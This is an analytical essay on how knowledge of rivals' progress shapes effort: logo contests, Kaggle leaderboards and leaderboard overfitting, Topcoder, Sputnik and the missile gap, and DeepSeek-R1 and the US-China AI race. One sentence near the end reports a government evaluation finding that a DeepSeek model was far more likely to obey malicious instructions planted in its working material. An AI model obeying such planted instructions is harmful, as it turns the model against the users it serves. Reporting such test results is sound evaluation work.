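Gross (2017) separated these two kinds of information in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, a study of 4,294 contests to design company logos. The average contest lasted nine days, offered $295 and attracted 37 designers. The sponsor could rate any design from one to five stars while the contest was open. Designers saw their own ratings and how many designs had received each rating, but not the ratings of specific rival designs.

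Sponsors who rated every design attracted about 14 fewer designers than those who rated none. Of the designers whose first rating was one star, 70 percent submitted nothing more, compared with 39 percent of those who got four or five stars. Designers were least likely to quit when they had about an even chance of winning and most likely to quit when they were almost certain to win or lose.

But the designers who stayed in the contest did improve. Gross compared designers who saw the rating of their first design before submitting a second with those whose rating came only after they had submitted it.

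| Rating of first design | Second design rated higher, first rating seen | Second design rated higher, first rating not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 51% | 26% |
| 2 stars | 41% | 27% |
| 3 stars | 26% | 17% |
| 4 stars | 11% | 6% |

Designers who wait for a rating might have improved without one, so Gross compared consecutive designs by the same person. He again found more improvement when a helpful rating had arrived between the two.

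To weigh the lost participation against the better designs, Gross estimated designers' costs and simulated contests between three designers under different feedback policies. Rating every design publicly reduced the number of designs by 10 percent but multiplied the number of five-star designs by about 5.5. The number of five-star designs rose by 15 percent when ratings only influenced who stayed, and about ninefold when ratings only helped designers improve. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from designers learning what the sponsor liked.

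In another simulation of the logo contests, designers saw only their own ratings. They submitted more designs than when all ratings were public, and slightly more of the designs earned five stars. Lemus and Marshall made the same comparison by removing the Kaggle leaderboard, but found that participation fell when players could not see their rivals' scores.

The difference may come from how contestants fall behind. Gross found that in the simulations with public ratings, designers often quit after the value of another attempt fell suddenly, typically because a rival had received a high rating. A Kaggle contestant who falls behind can more easily expect the lead to change hands again. But the logo simulations had only three designers each, and neither result comes from an experiment that hid rivals' scores while still showing contestants their own.

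### Originality against an equal rival

Feedback can also change what kind of work people attempt. In *Creativity Under Fire*, a companion study of 122 logo contests, Gross (2018) used image-comparison software to measure how closely each design resembled the designer's earlier ones, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (a perfect match).

Designers who received their first five-star rating usually followed it with a near copy. The similarity of their next design rose by about 0.9 compared with that of designers who had only low ratings. If one rival also had five stars, the increase was only about half as large, and additional five-star rivals made no further difference to originality. Designers with low ratings seldom reused their earlier work and did not change their approach in response to strong rivals.

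Heavy competition made even the best designers stop submitting. Highly rated designers were therefore most likely to produce an original design when they faced exactly one rival of similar quality, with roughly even odds of winning. This resembles the escape-competition effect, but it concerns the choice between a safe approach and a risky one. Gross also asked professional designers to rate the five-star designs on a finer scale. These professionals preferred the original designs on average but disagreed about them more, which suggests that originality was risky but beneficial on average.

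### Much stronger rivals

Topcoder, a website for programming contests, shows contestants their rivals' skill ratings before anyone has scored a point. In its regular matches, it randomly assigns programmers to rooms of up to 20 people and gives them 75 minutes to solve three problems.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, used the random assignment of programmers to rooms to study 755 contests with cash prizes. When the number of people in a room rose from 17 to 19, most programmers scored lower, the least skilled scored about the same, and a small group of the most skilled scored higher. The study measured the effect of more rivals, not better ones, but it shows that the same change can discourage most contestants and motivate the best.

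*Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of Topcoder, found that an extra superstar in a contest room lowered other programmers' scores by much more than an extra ordinary rival did. Scores fell most among programmers who were very good but not quite at the top. A small group just below the superstars did better, and there was some evidence that they worked harder.

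In records of what each programmer did, including how long they spent on a problem, Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that the programmers whose scores fell most were trying less or taking more risks. These programmers instead made more errors of logic, perhaps because of the pressure. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, which compares programmers near the rating that separates Topcoder's two divisions, describes the response to much stronger opponents as a reduction in effort. The studies disagree about the cause, and a drop in a follower's results is not enough to show that the follower has stopped trying.

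### Prizes for leading along the way

A sponsor who wants to keep trailing players in a contest can change the prize without changing the leaderboard. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) consider paying part of the prize to whoever leads at a set time before the deadline, or to the first player to reach a set score. In an ordinary contest, players hold back early on because rivals have plenty of time to overtake them, and later because the top score is already high.

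Suppose the prize is $1,000, an attempt costs $100, and a contestant can make one attempt in each half of the contest. Each attempt is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. The contestant expects to need more than 50 to lead at half-time and more than 95 to win at the end. If the whole prize goes to the final winner, an attempt has a 5 percent chance of earning $1,000, so it is worth $50 and the contestant never starts. If the half-time leader gets $300 and the final winner $700, the first attempt is worth $185 ($150 from the half-time prize and $35 from the final prize), so the contestant makes the attempt.

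Splitting the prize can also reduce effort. If a score above 88 were enough to win at the end, an attempt would be worth $120 under the single prize, and a contestant whose first attempt failed would try again. With the split prize, the second attempt would be worth only $84, and the contestant would stop after the first.

In simulations of the same 57 Kaggle contests, the best of these simple prize schemes produced top scores as high as a single final prize did, with 52 percent of the money. Lemus and Marshall also ran a trial with students in groups of up to five. In one version, 30 percent of the prize went to the first player to reach a milestone and the rest to the final leader, which raised performance by more than the model had predicted. However, they cite a two-stage laboratory contest in which Klein and Schmutzler found that a single final prize produced 41 percent more effort,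 so the benefit of splitting a prize depends on the contest.

### When the leaderboard is wrong

Contestants who submit repeatedly can raise their public scores without making better predictions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes one way to do this. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sets of random guesses. The contestant keeps the sets that scored above 50 percent and, for each record, chooses the answer that most of them gave. Each of these sets matches the hidden public answers slightly more often than chance, and combining them increases the advantage. If the public score uses 4,000 records, the combined entry will get about 57 percent of them right, but only about 50 percent of the private records.

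Contestants can do something similar less deliberately by keeping whichever changes raise their public score. In a Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, the team that led the public leaderboard said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team fell to eighth place in the final ranking.

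Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder, which shows contestants a new score only if it beats their own previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This stops contestants from accumulating small, lucky improvements. In a practical version, a statistical test sets the margin. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the error by ten, while the upper limit on the error under the Ladder rises by only about a quarter.

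*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identifies a way to defeat the Ladder when the public score uses few records, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the Ladder needs more records if one contestant can hold several accounts.

The problem seems modest in practice. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions and found that they hardly changed, because contestants had done little of this kind of fitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a wider 2019 analysis of Kaggle contests that also found little of it on a large scale.

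Chance causes a more common error. When Blum and Hardt tested the top ten public entries on the private data, only those in eighth and ninth place differed from the leader by more than chance could explain. A leaderboard can therefore measure everyone's progress accurately without reliably showing who is first. Contestants who treat a small gap in rank as real may quit or relax for no good reason.

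### From leaderboards to other races

Much of the evidence in favour of leaderboards comes from contests with hundreds of teams. A sponsor needs only one excellent entry, so it loses little when weak teams quit, especially if strong ones work harder. In a race between two firms, the same discouragement could leave the leader with no competition. The student trial suggests that a leaderboard can also help with only five players, but those players all started level. Neither study can show whether a visible leader deters or attracts new entrants, because the trial assigned players to contests and every Kaggle contest in the larger study had a leaderboard.

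Kaggle contestants can also stay in or leave easily. They commit effort one submission at a time, whereas a firm has to keep paying its research staff, so news of a large gap could reduce effort more in a race between firms.

The deadline also protects followers by letting them plan a late effort, which they could not do in a race without one. Kaggle teams make about a fifth of their submissions in the last tenth of the contest.

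Kaggle also provides unusually good information about contestants' progress. The public score measures almost exactly what the sponsor wants and appears without delay. Contestants must submit their work to learn how well it performs, and Lemus and Marshall found no sign that they saved their best submissions for the end. A firm that can test its work in private can choose which results to reveal, so outsiders may have to estimate its progress from what it has published.

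A hasty submission on Kaggle gets a low score and wastes some of the contestant's time, but it harms no one else. If each attempt could injure people outside the race, a leaderboard that increased attempts by 21 percent might do more harm than good, even if it also improved the winning result.

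## Sputnik and the missile gap

Rival governments have no leaderboard to show who is ahead, so in the 1950s American officials judged Soviet progress from spy planes, radar, defectors and Soviet boasts, while the public relied on the news. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Many also came to believe in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to American cities. The Soviets were first into space, but they never built the missile force that Americans feared.

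### What officials knew before Sputnik

Sputnik did not surprise the government. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the warnings through CIA records. In December 1955 analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could happen that year. Analysts briefed President Dwight Eisenhower repeatedly but could not give him a date.

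Officials also told Eisenhower that being first would matter. A policy paper he approved in May 1955 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for the first country to launch a satellite, and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller called it a race that the United States must not lose. Eisenhower still chose Vanguard, a Navy project with better scientific instruments, over an Army proposal that would have been ready a year sooner. He did not want the satellite to delay military missiles. He also wanted a peaceful satellite to establish that satellites could pass over any country, which would clear the way for spy satellites. Sputnik's flight set that precedent, because no government protested when it passed overhead.

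At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the American satellite programme had never been a race. Photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in ICBMs, but he kept them secret. In November, CIA director Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused. The public therefore saw the Soviet success without seeing the evidence that reassured the president.

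Officials had expected a Soviet satellite for two years but hardly changed their pace until the public reacted to Sputnik. Eisenhower had good information about the gap but misjudged the value of the prize, much as Elisha Gray did with the telephone. Public alarm then increased that value, because each later "first" in space counted as a test of the two countries.

### What Sputnik changed

On 8 October Eisenhower asked for an Army rocket as a second way to launch a satellite, and that rocket put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. A week later, on 7 February, the Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*, ARPA began with space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuels. Kris Yotam's wiki puts its initial funding at $520 million. Congress created the civilian space agency NASA later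 that year, and NASA took over ARPA's space projects and much of its money, so adding the two budgets would exaggerate the response.

On 2 September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, and in his signing statement he called it a four-year emergency measure. The law paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Krettek's *A Report from Washington* gives an estimated cost of $887 million over the four years, with $40 million to start.

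Supporters of the education act had wanted a similar law for years. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, recalled in *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an interview for the Senate Historical Office, that the Senate had repeatedly passed school-aid bills that then died in the House. After Sputnik he wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. McClure also invented the act's title, which he thought horrible but impossible to attack. In the House, Carl Elliott saw the same opportunity. According to WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, some historians think the crisis in science education was mostly rhetoric. Sputnik seems to have affected which bills could pass more than what their sponsors wanted.

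The space programme also began before Sputnik. The White House had announced plans for a satellite in July 1955, and the military was already developing long-range missiles. Sputnik brought more money and new organisations, and it made delay politically damaging. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the missile gap, counts about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or accelerated after the Soviet launches of 1957.

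### The race to the Moon

NASA's budget is the usual measure of the American response, but most of its growth came after the 1961 fiscal year, which ended in June. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* shows the budget rising from $331 million in fiscal 1959 to $964 million in fiscal 1961 and a peak of $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, so about 87 percent of the increase came in the last four years. By the end of June 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space, and President John F. Kennedy had asked Congress, on 25 May, to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon.

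Kennedy chose that goal partly because the United States might reach it first. On 20 April, eight days after Gagarin's flight, he sent his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, a memo asking whether any dramatic space project offered a chance of winning. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that the Soviets could well reach several nearer goals first. But a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' existing ones, and they probably did not have one yet. Von Braun's own team had been working on a large booster since 1958, funded first by ARPA and then by NASA.

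In the patent-race models, both rivals run towards a fixed goal, and a follower can only work harder, slow down or quit. Kennedy instead picked a new goal, distant enough that the Soviet head start mattered little. A firm that is behind may be able to do something similar by announcing a more ambitious product, provided customers or investors accept the new goal as the one that counts.

NASA's spending began to fall after 1965, four years before the Moon landing. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to the Moon programme's move from development and purchasing to operations. A leader may therefore spend less near the end of a race because the expensive work is finished rather than because it has relaxed.

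### Estimating missiles that nobody could find

The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of an ICBM the Soviets had tested in August 1957. That November a secret panel, the Gaither Committee, warned Eisenhower that the Soviets might soon have enough missiles to threaten America's bombers on the ground, and its report leaked to the press. Intelligence analysts made their largest error in December, when, according to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), they judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

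Kennedy said in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the missile gap would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June.

Other evidence suggested slower Soviet progress. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had tested about 25 ICBMs, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then, and concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies issued a lower forecast, though the Air Force dissented from it for the later years. The table compares that forecast with the one from September 1961 and with the numbers analysts later established. It counts launchers because a missile could not be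 fired without one.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to use in large numbers, and to wait for a better model. American analysts did not know this. They saw continued tests of a powerful and reliable missile and assumed that deployment would follow.

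Analysts also knew that they had not found a single operational launch site outside the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on guided missiles, calculated that building the forecast missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and he found no trace of them. But U-2 flights had covered only part of the country, so analysts decided they could not rule out more missiles. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, apparently because they started from different assumptions.

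### Domestic politics and the numbers

Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint from *The Wizards of Armageddon*, argues that self-interest drove the American response. The armed services wanted larger budgets, some officials wanted a more aggressive foreign policy, and Democrats wanted an issue to use against Eisenhower. The forecasts support this view. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo, lists the previous year's predictions of the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1961. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, predicted 200. The CIA predicted 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 50.

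Self-interest cannot explain the whole error, however. The Army and Navy had reason to keep the number low, and their forecast was still more than twelve times the true figure. Without evidence to constrain the estimates, each service's interests probably influenced which number it found plausible.

Politics also made the estimates harder to correct. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened a hearing by demanding to know why the standard had changed. Because the administration was under attack, a lower estimate looked like an excuse. The forecast was still much the same when Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, won the presidency that November.

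Better evidence arrived over the following year. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. A memo of 6 September, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, called the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". Later that month the agencies' *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented again and put the number at about 50.

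Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defense secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded by February or March, well before the official count fell, that the gap was in America's favour. But Gilpatric was also comparing explosive power, accuracy and reliability, and on those measures the United States could have been ahead even if the Soviet force had been much larger.

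### Why the build-up continued

The United States kept building missiles after officials learned that it was ahead, although it should have slowed down if effort depended only on the gap. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced that the government had accelerated deliveries of Polaris submarines, which carried nuclear missiles, and enlarged production capacity for the Minuteman, a new ICBM.

The September 1961 estimate changed analysts' view of current Soviet strength more than it changed their forecasts. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. Their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 turned out to be right, and a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964. An American planner deciding in 1961 what to build for 1965 had good reason to expect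 the Soviet force to keep growing.

The American plan also depended on more than whether the United States was ahead. Gilpatric said the aim was a force that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. A country can need more protected missiles for that purpose even when it already has more missiles than its rival. In a patent race, by contrast, effort beyond what it takes to finish first is wasted.

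Rivalry at home was a third reason. The Air Force's closest competitor for money was the Navy, and no news about the Soviet Union could end that contest. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, a recording in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for money for 2,000. He thought it acted partly out of fear of being left behind by the Navy, which had Polaris. When Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg visited missile sites to settle some strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to take their case directly to Kennedy. After months of argument, McNamara and Gilpatric recommended 1,000 missiles.

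The correction may still have limited the build-up. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with giving officials their first sound basis in over seven years for planning weapons purchases, and 1,000 Minutemen was half of what the Air Force had requested. Nobody can say how many the government would have bought if it had kept believing in the gap, or had never believed in it. But effort did not automatically return to its old level. By 1961 the belief had produced programmes, factories and officers whose careers depended on them, and these remained when the belief changed. In the race models, by contrast, a firm chooses a new level of effort whenever its position changes.

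The first half of the story also conflicts with the usual discouragement effect, since Americans who believed they were behind worked harder. They had less reason to give up than a firm in a patent race, because second place in a nuclear rivalry could mean destruction and withdrawing would not have ended the danger. The United States was also rich enough to catch up, and analysts expected its vulnerability to be brief because protected missile sites were on the way. The leader in a patent race may publish early results to make a rival quit. Khrushchev's boasts may have won him some short-term influence, but they helped persuade a stronger rival to build faster.

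### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far ahead. In excerpts printed by Time, he said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. Kennedy had read the speech in advance. Gilpatric later explained that the administration wanted to deter the Soviets over Berlin and to make European allies feel secure enough to spend more on conventional forces.

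Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had, but the speech revealed to them and the rest of the world that the Americans knew too. Khrushchev could no longer use an imaginary missile force to pressure the West.

About seven months later Khrushchev decided to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that Soviet leaders realised their bluff had failed and saw Cuba as a quick and cheap way to repair the balance. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), gave more weight to Khrushchev's wish to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In his memoirs, Khrushchev mentioned both motives and put the defence of Cuba first.

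The missile numbers make the strategic motive plausible. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. From Cuba, the same missiles could reach American cities. The Soviets planned to put 40 launchers there, for medium-range missiles and a longer-range type, when they had about 38 ICBM launchers at home. Khrushchev could roughly double the number of launchers that could hit the United States in a few months, without waiting for his new ICBMs.

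But the numbers do not show that the speech caused the decision. Khrushchev would have known about the imbalance anyway, and a wish to defend Cuba could have led him to the same plan. The speech probably mattered most because it made the imbalance public, which removed the easier option of bluffing. If Hilsman was right, Khrushchev behaved like the follower in *Two Ways to the Top*, who switches to a riskier method once the ordinary one becomes too slow.

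After the crisis, American analysts predicted in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that the Soviets would keep trying to "offset US superiority by other means", such as missile defences, rather than try to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons.

Learning of its lead could also tempt the leading side to attack. The American Prospect (1994) reports that in July 1961 military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with an assessment of plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that some of them apparently believed the United States would soon have a period of clear missile superiority. In 1961 and 1962, accurate knowledge of who was ahead gave each side a possible reason to take risks that could have started a nuclear war, whereas a discouraged follower or a confident leader in a patent race can at worst waste money or delay an invention.

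## DeepSeek-R1 and the US–China gap

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched the best model OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was then selling. Within a week the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. The day after he said this, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value. Anyone could download R1 and test it, whereas Americans in the 1950s could not inspect a Soviet missile. People therefore disagreed more about how far behind China still was than about what R1 could do.

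### What observers could see in January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first well-known models of this kind in September 2024 and kept its method secret. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with V3, a general model it had released in December 2024, and trained it by rewarding correct answers to problems a computer could check. In an early version, this training alone raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

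DeepSeek compared the finished R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming, percentile among human contestants) | 96.3 | 96.6 |

But OpenAI had a better model than o1. On 20 December it had announced much better results for o1's successor, o3, which it released the following April.

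DeepSeek's reported costs surprised people more than its models' scores did. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the then-common claim that DeepSeek had trained V3 for about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. The $5.6 million figure comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that this covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek later put at only $294,000.

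A fair comparison would be between final training runs. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote that month that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests a cost ratio closer to five or ten than to fifty. DeepSeek's figure was also about what specialists would have expected. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to DeepSeek's reported number.

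Estimates of the gap varied even then. Amodei thought V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In March the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that China's lag, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to about three in some core technologies, and that China led in a few areas.

These numbers can be checked against later data from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index. R1 scores 139 on the index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months before R1, scores 137, and o1, released one month before R1, scores 143. If American models improved at a steady rate between those two releases, they reached R1's level in late October 2024, about three months before R1 appeared. The scores' margins of error could move that date by weeks.

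In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calls this a backward-looking gap. It measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to pass o1 seems to have been a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025, seven months after o1. Using the same index and models, China in January 2025 was therefore about three months behind by the backward-looking measure and seven by the forward-looking one.

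### Who responded, and to what

The table lists the main responses in 2025 and some events that people often describe as responses. "Attributed" means that the person or company responsible named DeepSeek as a reason. "Already under way" means that the plan, or a public commitment to something like it, existed before R1.

| Date (2025) | Event | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June | Already under way |
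| 13 January | The Biden administration announces limits on exports of AI chips to most countries | Already under way |
| 20 January | China's premier, Li Qiang, hosts a meeting that includes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng | Already under way |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years | Already under way |
| 24 January | Meta plans capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, up from about $39 billion in 2024 | Already under way |
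| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17 percent | Plausibly linked |
| 27 January | President Donald Trump calls DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry | Attributed |
| 27 January | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says the company will bring some releases forward | Attributed |
| 29 January | Amodei argues that DeepSeek's progress makes chip export controls more important | Attributed |
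| 29 January | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-Max during the Lunar New Year holiday and compares it with DeepSeek-V3 | Plausibly linked |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Already under way |
| 4–6 February | Alphabet plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion | Already under way |
| 14 February | The Chinese search company Baidu says it will release its next models openly | Attributed |
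| 17 February | President Xi Jinping meets business leaders, including Liang | Plausibly linked |
| 24 February | Alibaba says it will spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years | Plausibly linked |
| 15 April | Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Plausibly linked |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019 | Plausibly linked |

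Stargate is the easiest of these to mistake for a response to R1, because its sponsors announced it the day after R1 came out. Journalists had reported an OpenAI project of that name in March 2024, and the sponsors could not have arranged $500 billion in a day. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had all told investors in autumn 2024 to expect higher spending in 2025. Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, so it was not one of the releases he later promised to bring forward.

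None of the responses attributed to R1 was a spending plan. Meta's budget shows that any change in spending may have been small. Its plan of 24 January implied spending about 60 percent more than in 2024. In April Meta raised the midpoint of its range by 9 percent, citing extra data centres and more expensive hardware. Even if R1 caused all of the April increase, that increase was much smaller than the one Meta had already planned.

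The timing of Nvidia's fall is also odd. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November and published the cost of V3 in December, and R1 had been out for a week. The change came over the weekend of 25 January, when DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The observation lag had ended long before that, but few investors had been looking.

### A smaller gap, a cheaper method or a useful argument

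In the race models, a follower that draws closer makes both rivals work harder, so R1 might have raised effort simply by showing that the gap was smaller than Americans thought. Trump's and Altman's statements fit this explanation, but the fall in Nvidia's shares does not. If investors had expected American developers to race harder, they should have expected them to buy more chips. Instead, investors seem to have concluded that good models needed fewer chips than they had thought, or that cheap competition would leave developers with less money to spend.

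That points to a second explanation, that companies were responding to the news about cost and method. A firm that learns of a cheaper way to make progress has a reason to use it whether it is level with its rivals or a year behind. The news would have had the same effect if an American university had published it. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not competing to build the most capable one, began a public project to reproduce it. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said his company had learned from DeepSeek that open release helps a model to spread. He was copying a strategy, and he could have done so whatever the size of the gap.

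The cost figure may have revealed little new information, since standard formulas predicted it. The method revealed more. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek explained how to build one.

R1 may also have served as an argument for policies that people already wanted, much as Sputnik helped the supporters of federal aid to education. On 6 January, two weeks before R1, Amodei co-wrote an article calling for strong chip controls. His essay of 29 January reached the same conclusion, citing DeepSeek as new evidence. Opponents of the controls also cited R1, as proof that the controls had failed. The US government restricted sales of the H20 chip in April, then said in July that it would allow them again.

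These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different responses to a widening gap. If the gap drives effort, American developers should have reduced their effort later in 2025. By December the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, which American models had reached in early April. The backward-looking gap had therefore grown from about three months to eight. Yet Alphabet had raised its spending plan for the year from $75 billion to more than $90 billion.

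This counts against the idea that China's position was driving American budgets, but not against the race models, because American developers were also racing each other. In December 2025 Epoch AI's scores for the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were 154, 152 and 150, with overlapping margins of error. Companies that close together have reason to work hard whatever China does, just as the US Air Force still had the Navy as a rival after the missile gap disappeared. Chinese companies also had a rival at home. Alibaba compared its January model with DeepSeek's, and may have been responding more to DeepSeek's new position within China than to a smaller gap with the United States.

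Better evidence would come from documents that companies and governments rarely publish. Budgets drafted before and after 20 January would show how much plans changed, while announcements show only the total. Drafts of bills and export rules would show which policies had been prepared in advance. Researchers could also compare R1 with later Chinese models that narrowed the gap without revealing a new method. If American budgets changed as much in response to those models as to R1, the gap would look more important than the method.

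### How large the gap is now

The US government began publishing its own measurements in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best American model outperformed the DeepSeek models on almost every test and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. In simulated tests, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on.

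CAISI did not use these results to estimate how many months behind DeepSeek was. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

In November 2025 CAISI found that a new model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, was the most capable in China but still trailed the leading American models. The following spring, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Part of the difference comes from the tests used. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained for.

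On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent respectively. CAISI's combined scores imply that GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so reporting only the mathematics result would wrongly suggest that China had caught up. The cost comparison had meanwhile reversed, with V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

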